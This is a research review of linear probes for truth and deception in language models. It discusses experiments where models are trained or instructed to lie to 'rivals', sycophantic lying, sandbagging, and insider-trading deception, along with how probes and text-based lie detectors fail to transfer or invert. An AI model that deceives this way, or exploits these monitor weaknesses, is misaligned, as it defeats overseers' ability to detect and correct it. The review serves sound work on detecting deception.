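In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B-chat using only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They suspected the probe had learned TruthfulQA's quirks, so they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained on 41 of them and tested on the other eight, which covered three tasks absent from the training data: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences.

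A difference-of-means probe was 70% accurate on these unseen tasks, and logistic regression was 69% accurate. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy. The difference-of-means probe reached 77% with Mistral-7B. Training on more tasks generally helped, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

This is a fair test, because the probe had never seen the test tasks, but it has two weaknesses. First, GPT models wrote the false answers for some datasets, including TriviaQA, one of the test sets, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the GPT models' style. Second, the probe reads the outputs of selected attention heads, joined into one long vector. The "hyperplane" is a boundary in that joined space, so it does not correspond to a single direction in the residual stream, where probes scored at least three points lower.

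*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes failed transfer to the models. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the 70B Instruct model. The trend is suggestive, but the paper used a weak criterion, counting any AUROC above chance (0.5) as transfer. A control rules out the possibility that the probes themselves create the separation between true and false statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights.

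Probes trained on simple statements also worked to some degree on exam questions and trivia. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B produced 20 answers to each trivia question. Overall, 55% of the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe classified as true. The published figures imply that the probe rejected about a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it was useful as a filter but missed most of the errors.

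### Directions that barely overlap

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's own answer was right. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred well between some general-knowledge datasets but poorly to or from biology and mathematics.

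The researchers compared pairs of probes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. Only the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair exceeded 0.7, and it also transferred well. Across all pairs, similarity and transfer correlated at 0.59. The researchers then trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates of the activation a weight of zero. Most pairs of these probes had less than 15% overlap in the coordinates they used.

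Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. The best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions also did much worse, even though Azizian and colleagues chose the weights using labels from the seventh dataset. A more complex probe, which could route each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear one.

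*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities. It compares directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value, and none was above 0.31.

"Orthogonal" overstates the first of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 indicates some overlap.

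The labels also make this test different from the one in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. When a model lacks the information to tell that its answer is wrong, its activations may not mark the answer as false. A probe trained to predict mistakes may then rely on signs that a mistake is likely, perhaps an obscure name in a trivia question or a long calculation in a math problem. These signs would differ between tasks even if the model had a single truth direction.

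### Rewording and extra steps

A transfer test can fail just because the probe learned the wrong thing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training a new probe on each altered version of a dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, machine-translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

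On the original true and false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, both on these statements and on exam questions and two other datasets. Larger models were not more robust. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B (a slope of −1.53) and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). It was about as steep for exam questions that the 8B model answered correctly as for the full set. Negating statements did not lower the AUROC once the probe had been trained on negated statements, but translating them lowered it considerably without raising perplexity.

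Some of this loss may occur because the altered statements no longer express the original fact, since a typo can garble the name that a statement is about and machine translation makes mistakes. The experiment also can't show whether there is one direction or several, because it never applies a probe trained on one version to another. It does suggest that strange wording leaves less information about truth for a probe to detect, even when the probe was trained on that wording.

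In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied how much work it takes to check a statement while keeping the subject fixed. The easiest statements were about the location of one city. Harder ones required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A parallel set used equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

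In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of steps affected how well truth probes transferred more than a change of subject did. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about single cities transferred to negated statements and to pairs joined with "and", but not to five-city counts. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, while one trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. The decline began with lists of three cities; with two, the model can check each city separately and needs no running count. Similarly, arithmetic probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements.

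Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could do the counting. If a model often miscounts, there is often no correct answer inside it for a probe to find, which may partly explain the 0.82. Harder statements were also longer. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

They also found that the direction depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, the single-city probe almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the two-dimensional account of negation, the polarity-sensitive direction dominates in early layers, is as strong as the general truth direction at layer 12, and fades by about layer 16. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their account may describe a temporary stage of the computation. The direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement and "Answer:" after it gave a direction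 almost perpendicular to the original one. Leaving out "Answer" largely restored the alignment, so the question alone did not cause the shift.

### Directions of different generality

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides are partly right because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. On this account, a probe trained on a single domain finds a mixture of these directions, which may fail in other domains even if a general direction exists.

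They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging the layer 33 activations over each response's tokens. Five datasets covered different types of truth: definitional ("A triangle is a polygon with three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical (the response judges whether an action is wrong). Two more datasets covered unusual kinds of lying.

| Data | Prompt | Response labelled honest | Response labelled a lie |
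|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional, empirical, logical, fictional | Asks for a fact | True claim | False claim |
| Sycophantic lying | An expert suggests an answer to an exam question | The model's original answer | A different answer, matching the expert's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Asks the model to pretend to be dishonest | False claim | True claim |

For the sycophantic data, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answer to each question with no expert present. They then added a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who states a preferred answer. Each lie has a matching honest case in which the same expert prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

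Probes trained and tested on the same dataset always had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes for the five truth types also transferred well to one another's datasets. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying.

The labels in the expectation-inverted data run opposite to literal truth, so a probe that read literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0 on it, and one that read whether the model was doing what the prompt asked would have an AUROC near 1. The actual score, near 0.5, fits neither. In the other direction, the probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the truth types, which suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

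Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain had failed to find it.

### Why ordinary angles mislead

Low cosine similarity had been one of the main arguments for separate directions. Ying and colleagues object that it counts every dimension equally, although activations vary a great deal along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. A difference between two probes along a dimension where nothing varies has no effect on their scores. They therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

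cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Suppose two probes, w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), are applied to activations with two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with variance 9 and the second with variance 0.1.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 1 − 1 = 0 | √(2 × 2) = 2 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis cosine | 9 − 0.1 = 8.9 | √(9.1 × 9.1) = 9.1 | 0.98 |

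Two perpendicular probes can give similar scores if activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, -1) are perpendicular, but they score an activation of (3, 0.3) as 3.3 and 2.7. Llama's activations are also uneven. They have 8,192 coordinates, but in this data most of the variation lies in fewer than 200 dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between probes, which takes this unevenness into account, explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

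The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a dataset's own probe ranks its statements almost perfectly, another probe will do well there to the extent that its scores agree with the first probe's. The measure doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't, but it does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate truth directions. The failed transfers reported by Azizian and colleagues still need explaining.

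### Erasing, retraining and steering

Ying and colleagues looked for general and domain-specific directions separately, adapting the repeated erasure that Elazar and colleagues had applied to grammar. They first trained probes on all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, a deception test from earlier work, and the next few directions also worked across domains. They erased these directions, then erased those that only some domains shared, and finally trained probes on single domains. Many of the resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

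They also erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one truth type, then retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes were still almost perfect on their own truth types, but they now transferred to only some of the others. So overlapping groups of truth types appear to share directions.

The evidence for general directions is more convincing than the evidence for domain-specific ones, because a direction that works on only one dataset could be tracking a shortcut instead of truth. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the true and false claims, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. Some of the "domain-specific truth" could be a pattern of phrasing in one batch of generated text.

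Ying and colleagues next asked whether post-training was responsible for the gap between sycophantic lying and the other types. Probes trained on other truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is only a correlation, and it is less robust than it looks from the Llama figures, because in two Qwen models the gap appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more strongly.

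Finally, they steered Llama-8B on about 1,000 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The average change was +0.05 for 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one, meaning that the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (+0.10 and −0.11) and close to zero when it favoured the wrong one. Domain-specific steering mostly made wrong answers less likely, while general steering made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

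Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. The evidence is weak, because the effects are tiny and the experiment doesn't compare them with those of random directions. The test also favoured the domain-specific directions. All its questions were factual, and so was much of the data behind those directions, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

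### What joint training can prove

Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer does not show that a general truth direction is missing. In the previous section's invented negation example, the probe trained on affirmative statements failed to transfer even though a general direction existed.

However, the success of a jointly trained probe doesn't show that its training domains share one truth feature, because the probe could be combining several unrelated ones. Suppose truth moves a model's activations by (2, 0) for geography and by (0, 2) for arithmetic. A probe trained on either domain is useless on the other, but a probe along (1, 1) gets an AUROC of 1 on both because it adds the two detectors together. Azizian and colleagues found something similar with seven datasets. A probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than the separate probes, and so did the sum of the separate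 probes.

Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training is more informative, and the results of such tests are mixed. Liu and colleagues got about 70% accuracy on new tasks, while Azizian and colleagues saw large drops. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among five types of truth but not to two new kinds of lying. A probe trained jointly on several domains may formally meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition on those domains, but that is little evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

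The expectation-inverted data raises a more basic problem with calling the joint direction "truth". To do well on all the datasets, the probe has to score true claims above false ones after a request for a fact, and false claims above true ones after a request for dishonesty. A probe that detected only literal truth could not do both. One control would be to reverse the labels of an ordinary domain, such as logic, and repeat the joint training. If the new probe did equally well, joint training would be fitting whatever labels it was given. If it did much worse, the original labels would share a property that the model represents. The best candidate for that property is whether the response is the one the prompt calls for. This fits every row of the table of datasets, including the sycophantic one, where an exam question still calls for the correct answer whatever the expert prefers.

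## Truth versus the answer a model is expected to give

Most prompts call for a true answer. The expected answer differs from the truth only when a prompt calls for something false, which is also when people would most want a working truth probe.

### Truth, estimate, prescription and lie

Whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model's best estimate is the answer its information best supports, and it can be wrong. The prescribed answer is the one the task or prompt calls for. It may be false, and the model may not give it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that a model makes while knowing it is false. By this definition, a lie contradicts both the truth and the model's best estimate.

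Suppose a railway company uses a language model to answer questions from a timetable, which lists a 9:15 train. The company instructs the model to tell passengers what the timetable shows and to tell a rival company's employees the opposite. Someone asks whether the 9:15 is running.

| Who asks | Truth | Best estimate | Prescribed answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Honest and true |
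| Passenger, but the train is cancelled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Honest mistake |
| Rival | Yes | Yes | No | No | Lie |
| Rival | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Honest, against instructions |
| Rival, but the train is cancelled | No | Yes | No | No | True by accident |

If a model relies on outdated information, such as an old timetable, a truth probe can at most read the model's best estimate of the answer. Researchers train deception probes instead to detect when the model is lying, which a probe can do without encoding which answer is right.

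### Why honest examples cannot identify a truth probe

Some truth probes score below chance when researchers apply them to a model that lies. Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if the researchers fitted the probe only where honest answers were expected, a below-chance score doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

When a model is expected to answer truthfully, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same on every example. Labeling the examples by truth or by prescribed answer therefore gives identical labels, and training on the same activations gives the same probe. Testing that probe on more examples of this kind can't show which property it detects, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing."

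Now apply the probe where the prompt calls for a lie. If there are only two possible answers, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true one. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for truth is then a pair that it ranks wrongly for the prescribed answer, and a tie counts as half for each. So on these trials

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A probe that reads the prescribed answer would score below chance on truth, whether or not the activations still encode the truth.

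Four invented trials show how this can happen. The first coordinate of each activation encodes the true answer, and the second encodes the prescribed answer three times as strongly.

| Prompt calls for | True answer | Prescribed answer | Activation | Score, fitted on honest trials | Score, fitted on all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Honesty | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
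| A lie | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A lie | 0 | 1 | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |

The difference-of-means probe fitted on the two honest trials is (1, 3). On the other two trials, it gives the higher score to the one whose true answer is 0, so its AUROC is 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. The first coordinate still encodes the truth, and fitting a probe with truth labels on all four trials gives (1, 0), which ranks both pairs correctly. Jayabahu notes the similarity to Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, where adding negated statements to the training data has the same effect.

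The argument doesn't establish which property a probe will follow on new data. If the activations encoded truth three times as strongly as the prescribed answer, instead of the reverse, the honest trials would give (3, 1) and the probe would rank the other two trials correctly for truth. A below-chance score is therefore ambiguous, and the argument doesn't show that aliasing caused any particular one.

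### The ally-and-rival game

To test this, Jayabahu used a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The prompt also supplies a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, which changes between trials so that the letter the model outputs doesn't reveal the bit.

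Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to give true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every evaluated rival trial. Logistic regression probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 in every run. Other models gave similar results, with two exceptions.

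| Model and source of the lying | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC, fitted on allies | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
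| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was wrong about half the time. The prescribed answer on rival trials was still the opposite of the truth, yet the ally-fitted probes mostly ranked those trials correctly for truth. Perhaps the inverted probes were tracking the answer the model was about to give, which doesn't vary across rival trials in these two models. The pattern across layers fits that explanation, because in every inverting case that Jayabahu plotted, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer and reversed the ranking later. But Jayabahu's results don't include the comparison needed to tell whether the inverted probes tracked the prescribed answer or the model's own.

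The jump from 0.006 to 1.000 overstates the gain. With its sign flipped, the ally-fitted probe would score 0.994, so it was already picking up something closely related to the truth. The probe fitted on both ally and rival trials could learn the sign from labelled rival trials, and it had about 700 training examples instead of 350. Jayabahu didn't compare the two probes using equal amounts of training data. The records also don't include the second probe's scores on held-out ally trials, which would show whether it worked for both roles.

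A more serious problem is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. In the main experiment, a probe could read the bit by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But in a repeat of this experiment, the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered correctly on 73.3% of ally trials, and the ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374 at layer 40. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed. The near-zero score on a reliable liar therefore comes only from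 the version in which the prompt states the bit.

All of this is one author's work on one game with single-token answers, and the released files don't include the models, probes or activations. The identity between the two AUROCs doesn't depend on those files because it follows from the labels alone. The practical remedy is harder to apply elsewhere because it requires labelled examples of the model being asked to lie. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allowed no task-specific labels when it compared truth probing with other honesty methods, reasoning that honesty research matters most where people can't check the answers themselves.

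### Refitting and matching

Jayabahu found another case where a change in the probe can be mistaken for a change in the model. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When he fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each wording, its AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he instead fitted a probe on one wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, its AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one of those 14 wordings, both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

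A frozen probe isn't always better than one refitted on the new task. When Jayabahu fitted probes on the stated-bit task and applied them unchanged to the inferred-bit task, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes fitted on the inferred-bit task reached 1.000. Reporting both scores at least shows whether the result depends on whether the probe was refitted.

Comparing probe scores can also mislead when the models behave differently. In a version of the game without the letter code, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a rewarded Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. The instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials, so the gap does not show that only training hid the truth. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models, each with one rewarded and one instructed model. All of these models always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, and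 the probe scored 0.000 on every one.

### Activations under instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Other models complied less with the deceptive prompt; Mistral-7B, for example, still labelled 92% correctly.

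Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt and layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict the "True" or "False" answer. The probes worked well under all three prompts and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains when the models are told to deceive and that later layers reverse the answer.

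A model's activations may encode the truth even when it is prompted to deceive, but probes trained separately on honest and deceptive prompts can't establish this. When the model complies with the deceptive prompt, its answer is the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign flipped. Both probes could therefore be highly accurate even if the activations encoded only the coming answer. It would be more informative to train a probe on the honest prompts and apply it unchanged to the deceptive ones. If it still ranked true statements above false ones, it would be tracking truth, whereas a reversed ranking would mean it was tracking the answer.

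Long and colleagues also compared average sparse-autoencoder features under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. In Llama, on statements about cities, the honest and deceptive averages diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close. These averages combine true and false statements, so they provide little evidence of how the model represents the truth of any one statement. The wording of the deceptive instruction could alone explain the divergence.

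### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect deception directly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training data pair the same factual statement with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers insert the statement as the model's response instead of letting the model write one. They then train a logistic regression to predict, from the response's activations, which prompt the model was given. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the claim true or false.

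The resulting probe transferred well. Jayabahu reports an AUROC of between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception, in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations (sandbagging). But the probe also sometimes flagged honest responses. Jayabahu quotes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' own caution that the probe partly depends on whether "the scenario [is] deception related" and not only on whether the response is deceptive.

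Since the inserted statements are the same under both prompts, the training labels mark an instruction to deceive and carry no information about whether the response is false. When a model writes its own answers, the instruction and the lie can differ. If half the prompts ask for honesty and half for a lie, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest prompt) + lying rate under the deceptive prompt]

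In the rival game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one. The label for lying therefore matched the label for being told to lie on ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials. If the model always obeyed, the two labels would match on every trial, and we couldn't tell from the data whether a probe had learned to detect lying or the instruction to lie.

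In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models using factual questions and prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. The models still answered correctly in an estimated 29% to 41% of the examples that asked for a false answer. The 27B model's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the examples where the model gave the false answer requested and 0.998 on those where it didn't. The 4B model showed the same pattern. So these probes detected the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the prompt induces, but not whether the answer was a lie.

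### How far deception probes transfer

Kumar also trained probes on role-played deception and on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally. The AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
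| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Every probe was almost perfect on its own kind of data, but only one transferred even moderately well to another kind. The 0.147 means the probe consistently scored honest MASK responses as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. The corresponding figure was 0.215 for the 4B model but 0.753 for the 12B model. Because the reversal appears at some model sizes and not others, it looks more like an accident of what each probe learned than a general fact about deception.

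Kumar concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction, partly because probes restricted to the direction of greatest variance scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But a logistic regression probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The low scores show only that the direction of greatest variance isn't the one that best separates the classes. The failed transfers are better evidence for Kumar's view.

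Changes of style also hurt the probes. When prompts asked for answers in the style of a pirate, a robot or one of six other styles, the 27B model's probe fell to an average of 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and a new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data. However, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained at layer 34 without the extra styles already averaged about 0.92, so most of the improvement came with the change of layer.

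Natarajan and colleagues tested how much a probe's performance depends on the prompts used to train it. They trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with different prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

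With Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original prompts, the Gemma probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. The best general-purpose prompt pair raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset, such as one about lying under pressure for the MASK questions, raised it to 0.797.

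That last figure is inflated because it relies on choosing probes by their test results. When Natarajan and colleagues instead chose a probe using half of each dataset, it was the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 sets. Specialised probes seem to help, but someone has to know in advance what kind of deception to look for.

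One MASK example resembles Jayabahu's problem. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company, but it truthfully admits that Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flags this honest answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. That would explain a score below chance, but one example isn't enough to confirm this explanation. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused this result, and the argument about truth labels doesn't apply directly to deception labels.

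As with truth probes, a more general direction may exist even when a probe transfers poorly. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studied probes trained on role-playing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested on insider trading and sandbagging. Restricting the activations to a small set of their principal components made transfer nearly as good as training on the test domain. Finding those components without labels from the new domain is harder. The paper used a language model to judge whether the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component suggested a transferable contrast. This closed 78% of the gap to the best attainable result on one insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging.

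*Rift* (2026) reports much broader transfer. A probe trained on Qwen's lies also detected lies in Phi-3 and SmolLM2 when each model's activations were expressed as similarities to 48 shared anchors. Within a model family, transfer between ways of eliciting a lie averaged 0.873. A probe trained only on English lies reached an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. When honest and deceptive answers had the same length, the result across languages held, but the results across model families were mixed. Testing in other languages doesn't show whether the probe detects lying or the instruction to lie, so Kumar's comparison of successful and failed lies would be a useful further test.

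### Lie detectors that read text

Detectors that read transcripts instead of activations have similar trouble. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings. In many settings they first asked a question neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked it again under pressure. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether the model in a transcript had lied. On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

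Detectors transferred better between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. Those trained on models denying that they could produce ASCII art also detected models playing chess badly on purpose, and both cases involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. So poor transfer isn't limited to linear probes or to activations. The labels may be part of the problem, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it acted as a judge with the ground truth available. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a persona may change what a model believes during role-play. If so, some answers labelled as lies match the model's best estimate at the time, and a detector trained on them learns to recognise a change of context.

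### What developers report

Some developers now look at internal states when they assess new models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes MASK among its honesty evaluations and reports white-box analyses, which examine a model's internals, in a separate section. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the card, these analyses regularly found representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation active while the model was doing something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them.

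This is evidence that internal monitoring can detect what written reasoning leaves out, but it concerns the model's conduct, not the truth of its statements. A concealment feature could be active whenever the railway company's model misled a rival, and a developer still couldn't tell from it whether the 9:15 was running. To use such a feature as a lie detector, the developer would also need to know how often it is active when a model is only writing about concealment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe sometimes responded to text about deception when the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

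## Whether a model uses the direction a probe finds

A probe can flag lies even if the model never uses the direction the probe finds. Whether the model uses that direction matters for correcting the model by editing its activations, and for calling the direction a belief, since Herrmann and Levinstein require that the model rely on it.

### How a direction can be idle

Later layers read the residual stream through their own matrices. If those matrices map a direction to zero, or if no later computation depends on the result, changing the activation along that direction will not affect the output, even if a probe can read it perfectly.

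Suppose a model records a statement's truth value in two coordinates, x and y. True statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (0, 0), so a probe on either coordinate has an AUROC of 1. The table shows the model's answer after each of four edits, under three rules the later layers might follow.

| Later layers answer TRUE if | True statement, x erased | True statement, y erased | False statement, 1 added to y | False statement, 2 added to y |
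|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0.5 | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |
| x > 0.5 or y > 0.5 | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| x > 0.5 or y > 1.5 | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |

Under the first rule, the answer doesn't depend on y, so editing y never changes it. Under the second rule, the model uses both coordinates, but erasing one changes nothing because the other is enough to produce the same answer. So when erasing a direction leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still use that direction. Under the third rule, y never affects an unedited answer because it never exceeds 1, but adding 2 to it flips the answer. Steering can therefore show that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

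Patching avoids this last problem because it copies a value that the model produced. Copying y from a true statement into a false one gives y = 1, and under the third rule the answer stays FALSE, as it should. Copying the whole activation flips the answer under every rule, so it doesn't show which coordinate was responsible.

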